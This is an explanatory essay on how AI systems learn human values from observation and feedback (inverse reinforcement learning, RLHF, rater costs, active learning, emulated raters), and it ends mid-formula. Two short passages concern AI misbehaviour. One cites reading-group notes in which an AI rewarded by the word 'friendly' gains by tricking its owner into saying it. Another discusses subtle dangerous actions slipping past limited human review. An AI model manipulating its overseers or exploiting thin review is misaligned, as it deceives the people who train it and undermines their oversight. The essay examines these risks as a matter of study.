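# Learning human values from observation and feedback: how much judgement people can supply, and whether emulated people could supply more

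## How AI systems learn values by watching people and by being judged

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from evidence, instead of having a programmer write its goal by hand. The evidence comes mainly from observing what people do or from having people judge what the system does. Both methods depend on people, who have limited time and usually want to be paid, so they may not be able to supply enough teaching. One proposed remedy is to use emulated people, which are computer models of particular human brains that an operator could copy and perhaps run faster than a living brain. Whether emulated people could add much depends on what the learning methods need from a human being.

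### Why nobody simply writes the goal down

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and some rule has to assign it. The rule is easy to write for an Atari game, which already keeps score, but hard to write for a robot that should scramble an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) use the egg example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and point out that the programmer would have to state the reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A rough approximation often produces a robot that satisfies the rule without doing what the programmer wanted. Abbeel and Ng describe the same difficulty with driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver constantly trades speed against safety and comfort, but could hardly state the rates at which she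 does it.

Broader values are even harder to learn. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) review 172 papers and complain that guidelines too often describe values vaguely, so each developer has to interpret them afresh. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is effectively impossible to capture complex human values in a single reward function.

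Machine learning offers a way round this problem because it is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* builds on that strength. It also distinguishes learning what a person cares about from imitating her, since a system that had learned her aims could pursue them more skilfully than she can, while a perfect imitator would only match her. One reader objected that "learn it from the data" is itself a hand-written instruction, because somebody still has to specify what counts as the person's behaviour and how to interpret her inconsistencies. The objection seems right, and the essay's author agreed that ambitious value learning is difficult. Every method of value learning relies on some hand-written assumptions about how people choose.

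Value learning also differs from rewarding a system with praise. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". If the word itself is the reward, the system gains by tricking the owner into saying it more often. The system gains nothing from the trick if it is maximising some hidden quantity and uses the word only as evidence about that quantity, because the trick makes the evidence worthless.

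### Learning from what people do

In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to behave from rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with observed behaviour and looks for the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, that best explains it.

The simplest assumption would be that people always take the best action open to them. Real people slip, though, and a single slip would then rule out the true answer. So researchers usually assume that a person picks better actions more often, without picking them every time:

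P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation the person is in and a is an action she could take. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect, now and later, if she takes that action and acts well afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The parameter β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best action nearly every time.

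Psychologists and economists use the same rule and call it Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it by assuming that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the rule describes people who fail to choose the best option, but not people who are still learning what they like.

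Suppose an observer wants to infer how much a commuter values an hour of her time, and thinks $12 and $18 are equally likely at the start. The commuter can drive to work by a free road or by a toll road that costs $5 and saves 20 minutes. The time saved is worth $4 to her at $12 an hour and $6 at $18 an hour, so the toll road leaves her $1 worse off in the first case and $1 better off in the second. With β set to 1 and Q in dollars, she takes the toll road with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%, if she values an hour at $12, and with probability 73% if she values it at $18.

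Each morning on the toll road therefore multiplies the odds in favour of $18 by 73/27, which is again e, or about 2.7, and each morning on the free road divides them by the same amount. If she takes the toll road on four mornings out of five, the odds come to e³, roughly 20 to 1, and the observer can be 95% confident in the $18 figure.

The answer depends heavily on β. If the observer had assumed β = 3, each morning would have shifted the odds by a factor of 20, including the morning when she was talking on the phone and missed her exit. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiment, that setting β too high particularly harms the inferred reward, and recommends estimating β along with everything else.

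How much the observer learns also depends on the toll, which the observer does not set. At $15, both sorts of commuter would take the free road almost every day, and the observer would learn almost nothing from watching them for a year.

Google has applied the method to real roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward learned from 110 million routes that drivers and riders had taken while navigating, on a road network with some 200 million states. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the baseline matched a driver's route exactly 42.8% of the time and the learned reward did so 49.6% of the time, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, in the cities where data were available, the gain was 24%. Learning the goal clearly worked better than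 writing it down, but about half the drivers still took a different route from the one predicted, even though the task only involves choosing roads and the data are about as plentiful as data get.

In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate never closed and drivers went through. The model accounted for this by attaching a large positive reward to the gated stretch. This was the right correction for finding routes, but it poorly described what people in Nottingham value. The team concede that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer. More data would not necessarily remove them, since several different reward functions can produce the same routes.

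### Learning from people's judgements

AI systems can learn a task by watching people only if people can do it. Nobody can show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but anyone can judge whether it did one well. Similarly, Lambert notes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this difference.

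1. Take a question and sample two answers from the model.
2. Ask a rater, meaning whoever gives the judgement, which answer is better. The reply is called a comparison.
3. Fit a reward model to many such comparisons. This is a second model, which reads a question and an answer and puts out one number, predicting how highly a rater would score the answer.
4. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

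The third step needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, where r1 and r2 are the reward model's scores for the two answers:

P(1 preferred) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

Suppose the reward model gives answer 1 a score of 3 and answer 2 a score of 1. Since exp(3) is 20.1 and exp(1) is 2.7, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is 20.1/22.8, or 88%. The penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If she chooses answer 1, the penalty is 0.13 and the fitting procedure barely changes the scores. If she chooses answer 2, the penalty is 2.13 and the procedure moves the two scores closer together. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities best fit the choices. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, as with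 chess ratings, so scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88%.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, although the researchers made those comparisons themselves. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is plainly better.

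However, people had to keep supplying comparisons throughout training. In one test, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning. On the video game Pong, the resulting reward model captured only part of the aim, and the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys. A system in training drifts into behaviour that no rater has yet seen, and earlier judgements may be of little use in assessing it. Lambert describes a similar working assumption for language models, that comparisons should use outputs from the model being trained or a close relative of it, though he admits that the evidence for this is not well documented.

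OpenAI brought the method to general-purpose language models with InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the system to imitate and then ranked sets of four to nine of its answers. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect them, although comparisons from the same ranking contain much of the same information. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

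The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and other people's choices with 70%, so they had not just learned the taste of a few individuals. Still, the 40 contractors had gone through the same hiring process. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in any wider sense.

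### What each kind of evidence is good for

The two approaches have separate origins. The Google Maps team trace inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on control theory, and economists later developed their own version. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The comparison formula comes from a 1952 paper on ranking by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and the 2017 experiments combined it with deep neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) surveys later work, including methods that merge the separate reward model into a single training stage. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun, 2025) even treats the training of language models on human data as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

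Doing so makes mathematical sense because the commuter's choice rule becomes the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two options and β is 1. Jeon and colleagues make the general point that demonstrations and comparisons are both choices from a set of options, but the sets differ. A rater chooses between two options that she can see, while a person going about her business chooses, in theory, among everything she could have done.

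Their example is a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person is shown a path over the rug and a path around it, both ending at the goal, her choice reveals what she thinks about the rug but not about the goal. If she demonstrates a path herself, the robot learns about both, because she could have stopped somewhere else. A single demonstration can therefore teach the robot more than a single comparison, but only by relying on a guess about what she was choosing from. If the commuter has never heard of the toll road, for example, the fact that she takes the free road every morning doesn't show how much she values her time.

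Observations of behaviour are plentiful but ambiguous. Google got its 110 million routes without asking anyone a question, but it could not choose which routes people took. Feedback is scarce because people have to answer questions, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes collecting good comparisons on a large scale as expensive and time-consuming. The advantage of feedback is that the designer can aim a question at whatever is in doubt, which someone observing a driver's response to a $15 toll cannot do. But a comparison only shows which of two answers is better, and both may be wrong.

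Researchers can combine observation with feedback. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn both what a value such as safety means in a particular setting and how much weight a person gives it. They tested this only in simulation, on a firefighting scenario and a road network modelled on Shanghai's. On the roads, correlations among the values complicated the task. If the quick road is usually also the comfortable one, you can't tell from a driver's choices whether she cares about speed or comfort.

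### Emulations and simulated raters

If living people cannot answer enough questions, something else might answer on their behalf. There are two quite different candidates.

An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan and detailed enough to think and answer as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human. A simulated rater is a model, usually a language model, trained without a brain scan to predict how a person or group would judge. The reward model in RLHF is a narrow simulated rater, and developers now use language models more broadly to supply judgements that people used to give. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes this move beyond human-annotated data as one of the main developments in RLHF. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use no human data, and nobody has published the proportions of human and AI judgements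 used to train the latest models.

An early proposal by Paul Christiano falls somewhere between the two. As *Superintelligence 21* summarises it, the AI's goal would be whatever a certain "virtual human" would report his values to be if he had a great deal of computing power and could copy himself. The virtual human is the simplest system that matches high-resolution data about a real person. He is meant to think as that person does, like an emulation, but he is selected for fitting the data, like a trained model.

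The difference matters most for questions the person has not yet been asked. If asked whether the commuter would pay extra for a quieter road, a simulated rater would answer from the patterns in its data, which might include her past choices and those of people like her. An emulation of her would have to think about it. It could recall the noise, weigh that against the money, and possibly change its mind partway through, as she might. The simulated rater can go wrong where it has little data, and the emulation where the scan or the model of the brain has missed something that affects her judgement.

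## How much judgement people can supply in a given time

Emulations and simulated raters would be worth the effort only if living people could not supply enough judgement. Information theory can help estimate how much people supply, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million.

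### The information in one comparison

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit. It carries less if the rater sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose she picks the better answer with probability q, and is equally likely to slip whichever of the two is better. Her verdict then carries

1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

H, the binary entropy, here measures the doubt that remains after she has answered. At q = 1 no doubt remains, so the comparison carries its full bit. At q = ½ her answer is no better than a coin toss, so H is 1 and the comparison carries no information.

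Nobody can observe q directly, because nobody has a list of right answers to check her against. But it is easy to count how often two raters agree, and the contractors who worked on InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. Two raters who err independently will agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

which gives q ≈ 0.84. H(0.84) is about 0.64, and the comparison therefore carries about 0.36 bit. A rater who is right five times out of six sounds fairly reliable, yet her mistakes destroy nearly two thirds of the information.

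If each comparison takes five minutes, she makes twelve an hour and supplies about 4.4 bits. A million comparisons would contain about 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes, roughly as much as the plain text of a long magazine article. They would take one person 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work.

### Which assumptions flatter the figure

The weakest assumption is that raters err independently. If both raters like long answers, they will often both choose a longer answer that is worse, and their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, lists several such biases, including a preference for flattery and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words.

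The calculation also assumes that nobody could have predicted the verdict. If the developer already had a model that picked the better answer nine times out of ten, asking the same rater would add only about 0.14 bit, because she would mostly confirm what the developer knew.

Comparisons also supply less information when they overlap. The 36 comparisons from one InstructGPT ranking of nine answers can hold at most 18.5 bits in total, because nine answers can be ordered in only 362,880 ways. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning the quirks of its examples at the expense of the general pattern.

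On the other hand, the calculation spreads mistakes evenly over all questions, which makes the figure too low. Raters who were always right on 46% of the questions and guessed at the rest would also agree 73% of the time. If the developer could tell the easy questions from the hard ones, the average comparison would then contain 0.46 bits. Some disagreement can also arise because people want different things, not because anyone is mistaken. A comparison then contains more information about the person who made it and less about everyone else.

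The 73% is only one measurement. A second group of InstructGPT contractors, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77% of the time, which would give 0.44 bit. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time, so careless contractors are probably not the main cause of the disagreement. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, used raters who were native English speakers with university degrees. Their agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across types of task. The average would give about 0.26 bit, although the conversion is rough because *HREF* compares each rater with the others as a group, not pair by pair.

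Some datasets report much higher agreement, but only after extensive cleaning. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA for which raters' first attempts tended to agree poorly. The team used up to five raters for each sample and kept the ratings of the three who agreed most. This is a sensible way to clean data, but the published agreement cannot serve as an estimate of q because it leaves out many disputed judgements.

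### What developers have collected and what they paid

The early collections were small and cheap. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. The experiments used 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that there was already little to gain from reducing the number of judgements further.

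The famous backflip took 900 comparisons, which could fit into 113 bytes at one bit each. A few hundred bytes can be enough when the simulator supplies all the physics and people only have to indicate which of its possible movements they want. But the method needs a minimum number of labels. When another team tried it with 350, in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), the robot managed one backflip in total.

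InstructGPT needed far more. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which amounts to between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The comparisons within each ranking overlap, so they hold at most 19 to 76 kilobytes of information, even if the contractors made no mistakes. The contractors wrote example answers for a further 13,000 prompts.

The developers of the leading models don't publish how much human feedback they now collect. Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of the process and says that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He says NVIDIA's collections are the largest recent public ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 40,476 pairs of answers, judged by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters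 of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair, and they could look things up on the internet but could not consult a language model.

That makes at least 120,000 judgements, which would have taken 10,000 hours at five minutes each. If we keep only the winner of each pair, the result fits into 5 kilobytes. Much of the effort went into having several raters judge the same pair. Three raters with a q of 0.84 supply 0.71 bit between them if they judge the same pair, but 1.09 bits if they judge three different pairs. Repetition does make the data cleaner, and it also exposes raters who aren't paying attention.

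Lambert estimates that a smaller commercial contract for preference data costs about $500,000. The vendor typically delivers the data in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer discards much of the early batches because the instructions still need work. He thinks developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that was never used in a finished model.

Pay for individual raters has risen far above the minimum wage. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for this kind of work. The advertised rates are the top of the market. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, pays an average of $111 an hour, while the average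 AI trainer in the industry earns about $31, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report that takes both figures from Mercor.

If each comparison takes five minutes, a bit of information would cost about $7 from an ordinary rater, $25 from Mercor's average professional and $90 from the best-paid lawyer. A million comparisons would cost $2.6 million in wages at the ordinary rate and $9 million at Mercor's average.

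Large developers can afford that. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by the technology news site The Information, which had seen a financial document from Mercor. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of it came from foundation model developers, and about two thirds went to the contractors. At $111 an hour, the contractors' share would pay for some 3.7 million hours of work. If they had spent all of that time on five-minute comparisons, they would have produced 44 million verdicts containing about 2 megabytes of information in total, which is less than the size of one photograph on many phones.

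In practice, experts spent much of their time on work other than giving verdicts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a former copywriter whom Mercor hired for a project with several hundred others. They invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what makes an answer ideal. Each task took several hours. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through it in a given week. Developers pay expert rates for hours of writing, which suggests that they don't consider bare verdicts the best use of an expert's time.

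Sources differ on whether there is a shortage. In her Stanford thesis *Scaling human feedback* (2023), Minae Kwon called existing ways of gathering feedback unsustainable because they were too expensive and took too much effort. Developers have since spent far more on feedback, so "unsustainable" was at least premature. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told the magazine Fast Company that demand for experts is three to four times what his company can supply. He has an obvious interest in this being true, but Lambert, who has bought such data, also says vendors are short of supply and tend to put their biggest customers first.

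### Why each judgement takes longer

Robot clips of a second or two are about the easiest thing anyone could judge. Even so, Christiano and colleagues found that once raters understood what they were seeing, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The system learned more from comparing longer clips than from comparing short ones, but less per frame the rater had to watch.

Text takes longer to judge. The average sample in HelpSteer3 has 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of 1,700 characters each. That total of 6,000 characters is about 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, not counting the time to check facts or write down reasons. The total was about 3,700 characters in the HelpSteer2 preference data, released five months earlier, and is 7,500 for HelpSteer3's code samples. The five minutes used in the calculation may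 therefore be an underestimate.

Checking takes longer still. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris considers an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could understand after enough work. He thinks this case is more central than the one discussions of oversight tend to concentrate on, an AI so clever that no human could follow what it does. The developer has to decide how much human time to spend on each action, and anything too subtle to spot in that time will get through. Shlegeris finds it implausible that people would fail to assess a dangerous action by an early powerful system if they spent the whole project's budget on it, but nobody will spend that much on one action.

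His example in the discussion below the essay is an AI that has to fix a bug. It writes some code, runs tests and submits the change for approval. A reviewer has to work out whether the change does its job and whether it opens a security hole, which requires understanding the tests and part of the surrounding program. If a thorough review takes two hours and the developer has 1,000 hours of reviewers' time for 100,000 changes, the reviewers can either spend 36 seconds on each change or check 500 properly and leave the other 99,500 unreviewed.

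However long the review takes, a verdict of "accept" or "reject" is still one bit at most. If reviewers were as accurate in every case as the InstructGPT contractors, the supply of information would fall off like this:

| What the rater judges | Time per verdict | Verdicts an hour | Bits an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short clips of a simulated robot | 4 seconds | 900 | about 330 |
| Two answers from a chatbot | 5 minutes | 12 | 4.4 |
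| A proposed change to a program | 2 hours | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The number of bits in a judgement is a poor measure of its importance. Learning that a change contains a security hole is worth more than learning which robot looks livelier, though each is one bit. Shlegeris also points out that larger models might learn more from each judgement, and it would then be best to collect far fewer judgements and spend far more on each. He doesn't claim to know whether they do, and asks for research on the trade-off. One reader replied with a paper that found that larger reinforcement learning models were more efficient in this way, although in a setting with several agents.

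The obvious way to save money is to give raters less time. bianet's *Humans in the machine* interviews a communications expert whose client, a leading AI developer, sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. Shorter time limits raise the number of judgements per hour but are likely to lower q, and the information in each comparison falls steeply as q falls. If accuracy dropped from 84% to 70%, each comparison would carry only 0.12 bit, so raters would have to work three times as fast to supply the same information per hour.

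Judgements can also arrive too late. Shlegeris distinguishes delay from a shortage of judgements, since an AI may sit idle while it waits for approval, and training on recent behaviour works less well when judgements are delayed. The vendors Lambert describes schedule sought-after experts weeks ahead. Hiring more people would produce more judgements but would not make any single one arrive sooner.

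### Answers that carry more than a bit

Most of these difficulties come from asking raters for so little information. A rater reads 1,000 words and gives a single click. Even HelpSteer3's six-point scale, which runs from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, can convey at most 2.6 bits per rating, and Lambert says that developers usually reduce such scales to a winner and a loser before training.

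Written feedback can contain much more information. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon. The HelpSteer3 raters wrote 10 to 50 words to justify each choice, which is up to 50 to 250 bits at five characters a word. Example answers contain even more information. Someone who spends three hours writing a 500-word answer and a list of criteria produces about 2,500 bits, or about 800 an hour.

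Some of the bits in written feedback reflect only the rater's choice of words, so the figures of 800 and 4.4 don't show that writing is nearly 200 times as good. One rater may call an answer "clearer" where another calls it "easier to follow", but the difference in wording reveals nothing about what either of them values. A learning system also has to interpret the text correctly. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert describes the alternatives to simple comparisons as "Richer signal, harder collection" and says that developers don't use them much in practice.

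Even the richest method could obtain only so much judgement in a given time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. Their simplest case is a good typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 bits a second at five characters a word and one bit a character. Very different activities give similar figures. The record-holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfold studied it for about 5.5 seconds, and since the cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, he took in about 12 bits a second. Champions at memorising binary digits take in 5 bits a second.

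The measure counts only what makes a difference to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key harder or blinking does not. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* also relies on the estimate, and notes that Zheng and Meister expect it to upset many people. Some of the rates in Zheng and Meister's table are several times higher, such as 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading English. So 10 bits a second is a round number and the true ceiling may well be 40, but the difference hardly matters for comparing ways to collect judgements.

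At 10 bits a second, a person who is awake for 16 hours produces 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes. Her behaviour in one day would therefore hold more information than the verdicts in a million comparisons. An hour of her behaviour would hold 36,000 bits, about 8,000 times what she could supply in an hour of comparing chatbot answers.

But very little of this information is about her values. The typist's 10 bits a second come from the manuscript, and would be much the same whatever she cared about. The commuter who chose each morning between a toll road and a free one might generate 18,000 bits by steering and braking during a half-hour drive. Her choice of road gives an observer 0.16 bit about whether she values an hour of her time at $12 or $18, less than half of what a rater supplies with one click.

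The factor of 8,000 is therefore an upper limit on how much more information anyone could get from each hour of a living person's time, whether by asking better questions or recording richer answers. Beyond that limit, more information would require more hours from somebody. An emulated person with the same habits of mind would still supply about 0.36 bit per comparison, so an operator would have to run many emulations, or run them fast, at a price per hour competitive with $31.

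## The view that each hour of human judgement can be made to teach more

Before paying for new sources of judgement, a developer can try to make better use of the judgement living people already supply. A rater who spends five minutes confirming a verdict that the reward model had already predicted teaches it almost nothing. On this view, much of the shortage comes from asking people the wrong questions, which better algorithms can fix without brain emulation.

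### Asking only where the answer is informative

Paul Christiano argues for this view in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*. He begins with image classification, where any number of developers can train on the same labelled photographs. Judgements of an AI system's behaviour are harder to reuse, because they apply to what that particular system did.

His example is a system that answers questions. A developer could collect answers written by people and train every new system to imitate them. But a system trained this way would get no credit for a good answer that looked different from the human one, and it wouldn't learn to say so when it doesn't know something that every person knows. If people score the system's own answers instead, it can learn to answer in whatever way works best, but its answers change during training, so people have to keep scoring them.

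Christiano lists three ways to manage with less human input. One is to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings, which is now standard practice, and the evaluator is called a reward model. Another is active learning, in which the developer asks people only about the cases where their answers are likely to be most informative. He also suggests semi-supervised learning, which combines a few judged examples with many unjudged ones. For instance, a model can use the unjudged examples to learn which examples resemble one another, so that a person's verdict on one also helps to assess similar ones.

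Saving money is only part of his motive. He thinks AI systems are generally easier to control when people take a large part in training them, and cheaper feedback would help such methods compete with ones that involve people less. He also prefers techniques that become more efficient as algorithms improve. A better learning algorithm might need fewer judgements from raters, who aren't getting any faster.

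### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Active learning reduces the number of questions but doesn't make any of them quicker to answer. The slowest answers are deliberative judgements, which a person reaches after long thought, study or discussion. A student might need five hours of fact-checking to discover that a recorded lecture is full of errors, and no developer could afford millions of judgements like that. Her impression after 30 seconds would cost almost nothing to collect, and it sometimes agrees with her final verdict.

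Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, collected quick and slow judgements from volunteers and trained models to predict the slow ones. The volunteers gave probabilities in answer to two sorts of question. Some called for rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and the volunteers could not look anything up. Others asked whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and for these the volunteers could search the internet.

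On an estimation question, each volunteer had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another minute to revise it, and three more minutes to revise it again. The limits for political statements were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers gathered about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

They then hid most of the slow judgements from the learning algorithms, to imitate a developer who had mainly bought quick ones. In the harshest version, the algorithms saw a slow judgement for only 3% of the pairings of a person with a question. These were the average squared errors in predicting slow judgements, taking the best algorithm in each case:

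| Method | Estimation questions | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Trained with all the slow judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Trained with 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |

The algorithms kept about two thirds of their advantage over guessing when given 3% of the slow judgements. But Evans and colleagues warn that their dataset has serious limitations. Extra time changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped, which made the slow judgements unusually easy to predict from quick ones. Each volunteer also answered too few questions for the researchers to distinguish real differences between people from noise.

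One of the two best algorithms pooled everybody's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering, so it could not make predictions about a question that nobody had answered yet. Today's language models could use the wording far better than the models of 2018, but they would not fix the other weaknesses. The questions also had factual answers. The team did ask researchers how useful they found particular papers for their own work, which is closer to a question about values, but too few volunteers took part. Ought, a research organisation that worked on the project, now lists the data-collection app as discontinued on its web page *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

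The experiment doesn't settle whether the idea works. Quick judgements can replace slow ones only where people's first impressions usually match their considered views, and a developer needs some slow judgements to find out where that is true.

### Picking the pair on which the reward model is divided

Google DeepMind has produced much stronger evidence for active learning. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model and 200,000 training prompts, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. They collected one comparison for each prompt.

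They tested their method against what they call offline RLHF, in which the developer collects all the comparisons on answers from the starting model before training either the reward model or the language model. The new method updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so the rater always judges answers from the current version of the language model.

It also tracks where the reward model is uncertain. A reward model ends in a small network, called a head, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 extra heads with different random starting values, which increased the number of parameters by well under 5%. The heads tend to give similar scores on matters that past comparisons have settled and different scores on the rest.

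For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Each head in the ensemble predicts the probability that one answer in a pair will beat the other. The rater then receives the pair whose predictions have the largest variance (the average squared distance from their mean).

A small example with four heads and three answers shows how the rule works. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, and the model writes a polite letter, a rude one, and a firm one that threatens to withhold rent. All four heads give the polite letter a score of 2 and the rude one −1. Heads 1 and 2 give the firm letter 0, while heads 3 and 4 give it 4. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into predictions:

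| Prediction | Heads 1 and 2 | Heads 3 and 4 | Variance | Information in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite beats rude | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Firm beats rude | 73% | 99% | 0.017 | 0.13 bit |
| Firm beats polite | 12% | 88% | 0.145 | 0.47 bit |

The last column shows how much information each comparison would give about which heads are right, assuming both camps are equally likely at the start. The rule picks the comparison between the firm letter and the polite one. If the rater prefers the firm letter, the odds that heads 3 and 4 are right rise from even to more than 7 to 1. In the actual method, each head adjusts its scores to fit the rater's verdict.

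A person's verdict on a pair of responses can be impossible to predict and still be useless. If the model had written two polite letters that differed by a comma, every head would have given each letter a 50% chance of being preferred. The variance would have been zero, so the rule avoids such pairs. For a real prompt that asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

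The new method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on choosing comparisons reported two- to fivefold gains, on a narrower range of prompts. They project that a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a thousandfold gain.

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, so a million comparisons could replace a billion collected offline only if the billion contributed at most a million bits to the result, or an average of a thousandth of a bit each. A gain of that size would reflect the inefficiency of offline collection as well as the quality of the new method. The 2017 experiment that gathered all its Pong comparisons at the beginning had already shown this inefficiency.

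The query rule accounts for only part of the tenfold gain, since a version that updated continually but picked its pairs at random also did much better than offline RLHF. In earlier attempts at continual updating, performance had improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every reinforcement signal.

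### What the projection and the simulated rater do to the claim

The tenfold gain is a measurement, but the thousandfold gain depends on the shape of a curve. With 200,000 training prompts and one comparison for each, the experiments could not go beyond 200,000 comparisons. To project further, Asghari and colleagues fitted this formula separately to each method:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

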